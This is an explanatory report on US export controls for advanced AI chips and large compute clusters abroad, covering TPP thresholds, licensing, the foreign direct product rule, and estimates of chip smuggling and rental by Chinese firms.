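# Limits on Large AI Chip Clusters Outside the United States

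## AI chips, clusters and export licenses

The United States government restricts the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use to build and run systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The restrictions began with sales to China and have since spread to much of the rest of the world, largely because a large cluster of chips in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf can serve a Chinese customer nearly as well as one in Shanghai. American officials have tried or considered capping the quantity of chips a country may receive, issuing licenses whose conditions tighten as a cluster grows, and requiring advance approval of the companies that run clusters. To judge these limits, it helps to know what the chips do, who ends up with them, and how American law can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States.

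### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. An AI model repeats the same multiplications and additions across enormous tables of numbers, and a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does this far faster than a laptop's main processor, which handles varied instructions a few at a time. The most common type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed for drawing images on a screen. Google designs a different type, the TPU. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. People in the industry call this computing power "compute".

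A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The developer starts with random weights, splits a batch of text or other data among the chips, and has each chip calculate how the weights should change to predict its share of the data a little better. The chips then exchange results, all apply the same correction, and move on to the next batch. A large training run repeats this many thousands of times.

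The amount of arithmetic is what forces developers to use so many chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a law firm's guide for owners of data centers, gives 10^26 operations as the size of training run at which a US rule of January 2025 began to control certain models themselves. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second at best, and in real training perhaps 40 percent of that. A single H100 would therefore need

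10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

which is almost 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need 29 days, if they kept the same efficiency. Memory is a constraint too. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 25 chips just to store the model, before any of the working data that training adds.

A GPU cluster is a set of such chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The network accounts for much of the engineering and a good deal of the cost. The chips must pool their results at every step, so a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive processors idle, and the same number of chips scattered over a hundred offices would be close to useless for training a large model.

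Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding in this respect. The weights stay fixed, and each request needs between one chip and a few dozen and runs independently of other requests. A company can therefore spread the work over many sites, including some near its customers. The total number of chips needed can still be huge when hundreds of millions of people use the model.

The same chips can do both training and inference, however, and a cluster's owner can switch between the two without replacing any hardware. Some newer training methods also blur the distinction, because the model produces many attempted answers, which is inference, and the developer rewards the good ones. It is hard to tell from outside what a cluster is doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only estimates of how five leading developers divided their computing power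 among research, training and inference, and a licensing officer who looks only at an order for chips has even less information.

### Who designs, makes, buys and rents the chips

American companies design nearly all AI chips. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum that draws on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 96 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Those three shares add up to 96 percent, so AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, is either in the remaining 4 percent or missing from the count. China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

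Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC buys its machines from a handful of suppliers, and the American ones matter a great deal for export law. American Action Forum lists five large suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

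Other manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers, so trade figures can be misleading. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76 percent of its fiscal year 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

A few companies buy a large share of AI chips. Nvidia's data center business brought in a record $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and Epoch AI notes that the company has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 31 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in fiscal 2026, down from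 48 percent two years earlier. These percentages don't measure the share of chips that went abroad, because an American cloud company can put its chips in Johor as well as in Virginia.

Many of the heaviest users of AI chips own very few. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. CoreWeave is one of a group of smaller firms whose whole business is renting out AI chips. Governments have also entered the market, especially in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, to build data centers. A cluster's owner and user may therefore come from two different countries while the cluster stands in a third, so an export rule has to specify which of these countries determines how it applies.

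### How an export license works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In documents from late 2026, BIS uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for what others call AI chips (BIS, 2026).

A good is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has authority over it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on the regulations' scope, such a good does not necessarily need a license. Whether it does depends on what it is, where it is going and who will get it. Exporters establish what a good is by looking up its classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

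Whether a sale needs a license can depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to sell these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. In May 2026, BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this applies even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a license.

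An exporter does not need an individual license for a shipment that qualifies for a license exception, a standing permission for shipments that meet stated conditions. In October 2023, BIS (2023) created the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which lets exporters ship certain less powerful chips if they notify BIS in advance and BIS does not object. Under a rule that BIS (2026) put into effect on July 10, 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies there can get AI chips without individual licenses, in line with an agreement on AI that the United States and the UAE reached in May 2025.

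Everyone else applies. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS looks at the parties to the deal and at the risk that the chips will end up in China or serve advanced AI or military projects. It does so under a review policy, which fixes in advance how the application leans:

- Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. The 2023 rule set this policy for most destinations that then needed a license, as long as the buyer had no headquarters or parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.
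- Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application with no declared leaning.
- Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal. The 2023 rule set this policy for shipments to China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

The review policy often matters more than the license requirement itself. A requirement with a presumption of approval mostly delays the buyer and lets the government see who is buying what, while one with a presumption of denial is close to a ban. BIS can also change a product's review policy without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

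Export controls still apply to a chip after it is delivered. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and a change of user or use within one country is an "in-country transfer". Either may need a separate license, even years after the original sale. Greenberg Traurig describes the controls as attaching to the hardware "in perpetuity", and warns that a data center operator outside the United States breaks the law if it knowingly buys chips that someone else exported without the necessary license. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

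Renting chips was long the major exception to these controls. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A company that could not lawfully receive a chip could therefore use one in someone else's data center. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and judges that the November 2026 rule narrowed the exception without abolishing it.

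### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Most AI chips start life outside the United States, and many never enter it. The EAR apply to everything inside the country and to American-origin goods anywhere, which does not obviously include a chip from a Taiwanese factory. They also apply to foreign goods with enough controlled American content, usually more than 25 percent by value, but that test counts parts and bundled software, and a bare chip may contain few American parts. The foreign direct product rule gets around the difficulty by asking what tools and know-how went into the product. Suppose that TSMC makes an advanced chip in Taiwan and a distributor sells it to a company in Malaysia. The reasoning goes like this:

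1. **The tools.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain technology or software subject to the EAR, such as controlled design software. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant in which even one "major component" is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and BIS expressly includes testing equipment. A single essential American machine on the production line can be enough.
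2. **The product.** The chip must fall under one of the listed classification numbers. An advanced AI chip does, under 3A090. An ordinary chip from the same plant might not.
3. **The destination.** The seller must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to a place within the rule's scope. That scope is now "any location worldwide", so there is not much left to be ignorant of. Building the chip into a server first does not help, because the rule also covers chips that will go into other equipment (apart from equipment in the least controlled category).
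4. **The license.** At this point the chip is subject to the EAR, and the seller has to check whether a sale to this Malaysian buyer needs a license. Since November 19, 2026 it generally does, unless the chips are for a qualifying company with American headquarters.
5. **Afterwards.** If the buyer later ships the chip to Thailand, that is a reexport. If it hands the chip to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. The seller's original license does not automatically cover either.

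The third step is fairly new. The November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covered only certain groups of countries, excluding some allies, plus buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Malaysia was not in those groups, so this rule covered a Taiwanese chip shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia but not one shipped to a Malaysian-owned company there. In January 2025, BIS extended the scope to the whole world as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule four months later, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS deliberately kept the worldwide wording when it formally repealed most of the rest.

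Companies in places such as Taiwan or Malaysia have reason to obey these rules, probably less because of fines than because BIS can restrict their supplies. BIS can deny a foreign company export privileges altogether or put it on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to sell it goods subject to the EAR. For a chipmaker whose production lines depend on American machines, spare parts and software, either would be far worse than a fine. The rule's practical force thus rests on chipmakers' dependence on American tools, which also gives BIS its claim to jurisdiction, and would weaken if they learned to do without those tools.

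### Timeline

- **October 2022:** BIS imposes new controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
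- **March 2026:** Press reports describe a draft Commerce Department rule that would tie license conditions to the size of a cluster.
- **November 2026:** BIS issues a rule on remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

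## How to measure a cluster and decide whether it is foreign

The AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both set their limits in total processing performance (TPP), a unit that hardly anyone outside export control uses. Companies announce their clusters in chips or megawatts, and analysts convert these into "H100-equivalents". A cluster can look large in one unit and modest in another. Deciding whether a cluster is foreign is just as hard, because the land, chips, staff and customer can come from four different countries.

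### From a chip to its TPP

Chip counts quickly go out of date as a measure of a cluster's size because newer chips are more powerful. One Nvidia GB300 does the work of several H100s, so "10,000 chips" means little without the model name. Even the model name can be ambiguous, because Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module that joins two GPUs to a CPU, while people who discuss export limits usually use it to mean a single GPU.

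TPP measures what the chip can do. The definition is in a technical note to classification number 3A090:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A manufacturer's published speed already includes this factor, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

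The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the operations per second by the bit length cancels this difference. If two formats still give different results, the higher result counts.

The published speeds for the H100 need one correction. Nvidia's specification sheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which half of the weights are zero and the chip skips them. TPP uses the speed without the shortcut ("dense" speed), which is half as high:

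3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit speed gives the same result. BIS's main threshold for controlling a chip is 4,800 TPP, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of the AI Diffusion Rule. The H100's TPP is more than three times that.

For its newer chips Nvidia publishes dense speeds directly:

| Chip (one GPU) | 8-bit speed, trillions per second | 4-bit speed, trillions per second | TPP | Maximum power |
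|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | not supported | 15,832 | 700 watts |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1,200 watts |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 1,400 watts |

Nvidia's sheets for complete racks of 72 GPUs match the per-GPU figures. Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second for a GB200 rack and 1,080,000 trillion for a GB300 rack, or 10,000 trillion and 15,000 trillion per GPU.

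TPP probably overstates how good a GB300 is for training. The GB300's TPP is 50 percent above the GB200's, but the whole gain comes from the 4-bit format, which Nvidia presents mainly as a format for inference. At eight bits the two chips are equally fast. Nvidia compares each chip's raw speed in its fastest format, which makes a GB300 worth 7.5 H100s. By TPP it is worth 3.8, and for a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers it is worth only 2.5.

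The unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it about 40 percent faster. That matters a lot for inference, because a chip has to read a model's weights repeatedly to produce an answer and often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. When BIS eased its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory speed to 6,500 gigabytes a second in addition to limiting TPP to 21,000. Applicants also have to state how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, which TPP doesn't measure either.

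### H100-equivalents, megawatts and training operations

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The unit lets analysts add up chips from different makers. A count of Nvidia GPUs would miss the chips Amazon designed for itself and built its huge site at New Carlisle, Indiana, around. The unit's weakness is that the result depends on the conversion method. Two hundred GB300s are 758 H100-equivalents by TPP but 500 by 8-bit speed, and published figures don't always include the method.

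A major advantage of measuring clusters in megawatts is that outsiders can estimate the figure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group looks for large data centers in news reports and satellite images, studies building permits and company disclosures, and then models each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Many figures in H100-equivalents are derived from megawatts. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power leading developers use from their disclosures of power capacity, where it can get them.

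The drawback of measuring by power is that newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. A megawatt provides about 23 million TPP with H100s and about 43 million with GB300s, counting only the maximum power of the chips themselves. A site also needs power for other processors, networking and cooling, so it matters which of these a power figure includes. Epoch AI's rankings use "IT power", which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling.

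The AI Diffusion Rule sets its threshold for model weights at 10^26 total training operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model. According to Faegre Drinker, the total includes later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. This total is closer to what worries governments than the number of chips is. But a licensing officer can't determine it from an order form, because a small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough, and a cluster that only does inference adds nothing to it.

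### The legal thresholds in chips

The table converts the main thresholds, using TPP to calculate the number of chips. The power figures include only the GPUs. The last column assumes that the H100s train in 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Threshold | TPP | H100s | GB300s | Power of the GB300s | Time for 10^26 operations on the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: computing power for customers from China and similar countries | 12 million | 758 | 200 | 0.28 megawatts | 10.6 years |
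| AI Diffusion Rule: yearly amount per recipient without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 | 0.63 megawatts | 4.7 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule: allocation for most countries | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 18 megawatts | 2 months |
| Draft rule of March 2026, as the press described it: 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 | 280 megawatts | 4 days |

The smallest of these amounts, 200 GB300s, takes up less than three of Nvidia's racks and fits in a single room. The largest is a thousand times as big, so it makes little sense to speak of a single threshold for a large cluster.

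The times in the last column come from the same calculation as the earlier one for 100,000 H100s, with a more exact speed. At 16 bits an H100 does 989 trillion operations a second at best, so 50,000 of them need

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds,

or about 58 days. With 758 of them the same run takes more than ten years, by which time the model would be hopelessly out of date. Two hundred GB300s have the same TPP as those 758 H100s but are even slower, at nearly 16 years, because their 4-bit speed doesn't help with 16-bit training. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

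So 12 million TPP is far too little for a run of this size, but it is still useful. In 90 days, 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a much smaller model or do substantial fine-tuning. Together they have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough to hold thirty copies of a model with a trillion weights, before allowing for the working memory each copy needs. A customer could use them to serve many users with a model that someone else had trained.

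### The largest clusters of late 2026

As of November 2026, the three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all in the United States. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

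There are two rough ways to estimate New Carlisle's size in H100-equivalents. The first is to extend the trend in the largest single site. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and put it at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. If the trend held, the record was about 1.5 million in November 2026. The second is to divide New Carlisle's power by the world average per H100-equivalent. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents drawing more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would also support about 1.5 million. The close match is partly luck, and the true number could easily be a few hundred thousand higher or lower.

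If the largest site has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it has about 2,000 times the computing power of the 12 million TPP threshold and could do 10^26 operations in two days. When BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the largest data center in the world had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice a country's allocation under the rule. By late 2026, the largest had about 30 times the allocation. BIS foresaw this growth, at least in outline. It wrote in the rule's preamble that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year" and planned clusters many times larger than any then in existence.

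### One cluster, linked sites or a whole country

A TPP figure also needs a definition of which chips it covers. Suppose a country has 50,000 H100s. If they are all in one hall on one fast network, they can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. If they are split evenly among fifty universities, each university would need eight years to finish the same run alone. The country's total stock, which is the same in both cases, is a fair guide to how much inference the country can do but a poor guide to whether anyone there can train a frontier model.

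The thresholds in the table set this boundary differently. The 790 million TPP threshold was a running total for a whole country. The 26.9 million threshold applied to each recipient per calendar year, so a company could have bought the equivalent of about 5,100 H100s over three years without a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million threshold applies to the computing power that a data center provides to certain customers, so a site of any size can apparently stay below it by limiting how much it provides to them.

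The November 2026 rule also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". If an operator has three sites that each rent 100 GB300s to a Chinese company, each site provides 6 million TPP, half of the threshold. If the sites count as linked, the total is 18 million TPP and the operator needs a license. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

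This definition is broad. Most large cloud companies connect their sites so that work can move between them, but these links are much weaker than the network inside a cluster. Whether distant sites can train one model together is a separate technical question, which matters more for fixed caps. For inference, adding up the chips across sites is reasonable, because a customer who uses 100 chips in each of three places gets the same service as one who uses 300 in one place.

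The threshold also doesn't account for time, because TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 199 GB300s for five years stays under 12 million TPP, while one that rents 400 for an afternoon exceeds it, if BIS applies the number literally. A limit on chip-hours would account for how long the chips are used, but the operator would have to keep records of use and BIS would have to trust those records.

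A government that watches only the largest clusters would miss most AI chips, though it would see the ones best suited to frontier training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American data centers in late 2025, roughly a sixth of the world total. The rest was in smaller sites or in places Epoch did not yet track.

### Four senses of "foreign"

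A cluster's location is the country where the chips are, and that country's courts, police and army can reach them. Its owner has legal title to the chips and can sell or move them. Its operator runs the machines day to day, holds the administrator passwords and decides whose jobs run. Its customer supplies the jobs. One company may fill several of these roles, but they are often split. For example, Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

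Which sense of "foreign" matters depends on the concern. Location matters if the concern is that a host government will seize the chips, while the customer matters if it is that Chinese developers will train models on rented chips. Export law uses several of the senses at once, and its headquarters test is based on the ultimate parent's headquarters, not the local subsidiary's.

An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia has a foreign location but an American owner and operator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), singles out Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a higher than normal risk of diversion. The exemption for companies with American headquarters still applies, provided that BIS receives certain reports, so the site is in effect American for this purpose. This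 holds even if the company leases the building from a Malaysian landlord, because the controls apply to the chips. But if the company provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, the separate control on remote access applies, because it covers data centers "wherever located".

A Gulf company's site in France is the reverse case, because Washington trusts the location but has been less sure about the owner. The AI Diffusion Rule put France on a short list of favored destinations. But Faegre Drinker points out that the license exception for those destinations excluded any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the list, and no Gulf state was on it. A French company could therefore have used the exception for a site in France, but an Abu Dhabi company could not. The November 2026 rule seems to have the opposite result for the Gulf company. Its location requirements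 don't apply to France, and its headquarters test covers China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. As long as the site stays below the threshold for customers from those places, the owner's Gulf nationality should not by itself trigger a license requirement.

Who operates the French site may matter more than either rule implies. The Gulf company could hire a French or American firm to run it, and might then have no direct access to the machines. If it instead ran the site remotely from Abu Dhabi, the French location would protect the chips from physical removal but do little to keep the company's staff out of the systems. A headquarters test would classify the site the same way in both cases.

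The hardest case is a Singaporean firm that owns and runs a cluster in Singapore and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The cluster is Singaporean by location, owner and operator, and no Chinese company holds a chip. Until November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard the rental as an export. BIS now calls its control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls" on shipments to Chinese companies, which amounts to treating the customer's nationality as a reason for control in its own right. The firm needs a license if it provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to Chinese customers, with an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

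A cluster can become foreign in this sense even if its chips never move. The Singaporean firm may buy its chips intending to serve only Japanese customers, lose those customers two years later, and rent the same machines to a company in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule covers such changes of use, even if whoever then has the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers indirect access. If the firm's customer is a Thai reseller and the reseller's customer is in Shenzhen, the cluster is serving a Chinese company, though the Singaporean firm may never have seen the contract that would prove it.

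## The argument that rivals will obtain or rent the computing power

American officials worry mainly about China, and a Singaporean firm with a customer in Shenzhen is the kind of case they have in mind. Their argument for limiting such clusters has four premises:

1. A large amount of computing power would give China military, cyber and AI advantages.
2. China cannot make enough AI chips of its own.
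3. Clusters in third countries are a practical way for it to get the computing power.
4. Limits on those clusters would close that way.

The argument needs all four. The third has the most evidence behind it and the fourth has the least.

### What China would gain

BIS gives AI itself as the reason for its November 2026 rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". There is decent evidence that the chips matter for training. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own and whose training hardware is known, and finds that only two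 used Chinese chips. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Military use is harder to establish. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek reach "frontier" performance on export-controlled chips. It also cited research on the use of DeepSeek's models in Chinese military and police systems, though one of those analyses concerns "non-combat duties". C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, has more direct evidence. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.

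The quantities in this evidence are too small for any limit on large clusters to affect. Fifty-six chips fill seven ordinary servers. DeepSeek also didn't need a foreign cluster for the two models that made it famous. According to CNAS, it trained both on H800s, a chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. An army needs only a modest number of chips to run a finished model.

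A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. The number of chips matters for training the next generation of models and for running very many copies of a model at once. Concerns about hacking mainly involve the second use, because a model that can find flaws in software can search thousands of programs in parallel, and the number of chips limits how many it can search at once. But this is an inference from how the models work, and none of the smuggling and rental cases below includes public evidence that anyone used the chips for hacking.

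Forecasters disagree about the second premise. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected that Chinese factories could meet a large domestic demand. Many Chinese buyers have paid smugglers for chips, which suggests that they still want more than they can get at home.

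### How many chips smugglers have moved

A cluster abroad can supply China with computing power in two ways. Someone can ship the chips to China, or a Chinese company can use them where they are.

CNAS estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and collects the results. The model has two routes:

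- **Small sellers.** Shell companies buy modest lots from resellers, relabel them and send them on. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. A middling draw, such as 75 sellers with 130 chips a month each, gives 117,000 chips a year.
- **Cloud companies as fronts.** Between one and ten real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them.

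CNAS estimated a 75 percent chance that small sellers were the only major route in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that both major routes were in use. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much a typical small seller sells, which nobody knows well. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips but had confirmed only 25.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the trade in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales it up for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as CNAS did, and gets about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of all AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.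 Epoch also compares its results with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

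These figures share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch used the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. The other half of Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling it assumes is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, which multiplies the discounted allegations by four. At 10 percent the multiplier would be ten, and at 80 percent it would be 1.25. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable without better data, but those rates are weak evidence about chip smuggling.

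According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but bookkeeping might explain at least part of it, because importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they sent them. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

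The criminal cases leave little doubt that large-scale smuggling exists:

- The Justice Department has charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth arrived, according to Epoch AI, but it also states that most of the servers the company ordered went there.
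- In a June 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cites federal cases over $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s, and over chips that went to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- In August 2025 federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals who allegedly used a company in El Monte, California, to send China chips worth tens of millions of dollars, as described in Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025).
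- Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which the media have linked to Nvidia chips.

Most of these are still accusations. One exception in Epoch's data is the case of a company called Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim was hard to maintain by the spring of 2026, when prosecutors charged six men in three weeks with chip smuggling, as an opinion piece in CyberScoop pointed out.

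### Renting and owning chips abroad

Renting computing power required no smuggling, because BIS did not count it as an export. The 2009 and 2014 opinions were based on the fact that export law controls items, such as machines, programs and technical documents. A customer who rents computing power uploads data and downloads the result, but the chips that process the data stay where they are. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also saw no export when foreigners used a program on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

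This made sense when the typical result was a weather forecast or an engineering calculation. With AI, the result can be the valuable thing. The customer downloads a finished model after a training run, so for that one job, renting the chips has been about as good as owning them.

After that job, renting is worse for the customer than buying, because the chips' owner can end a tenant's access, which a seller can't do once a chip is in Shenzhen. Some analysts who favor tight controls on sales therefore support renting. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a CNAS commentary that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them.

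In the best-known rental in Southeast Asia, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in local data centers to build AI models, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware adds that their company had done this before, through a Singapore subsidiary that signed the rental agreement. When Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data center company asked its client to register a business in Malaysia instead. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports. Under the BIS opinions, the rental itself did not breach American export controls.

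Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, the number available to rent out of about 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Most of the customers were surely not Chinese. But if Chinese companies had rented one-fourteenth of that 9 million, they would have had as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips.

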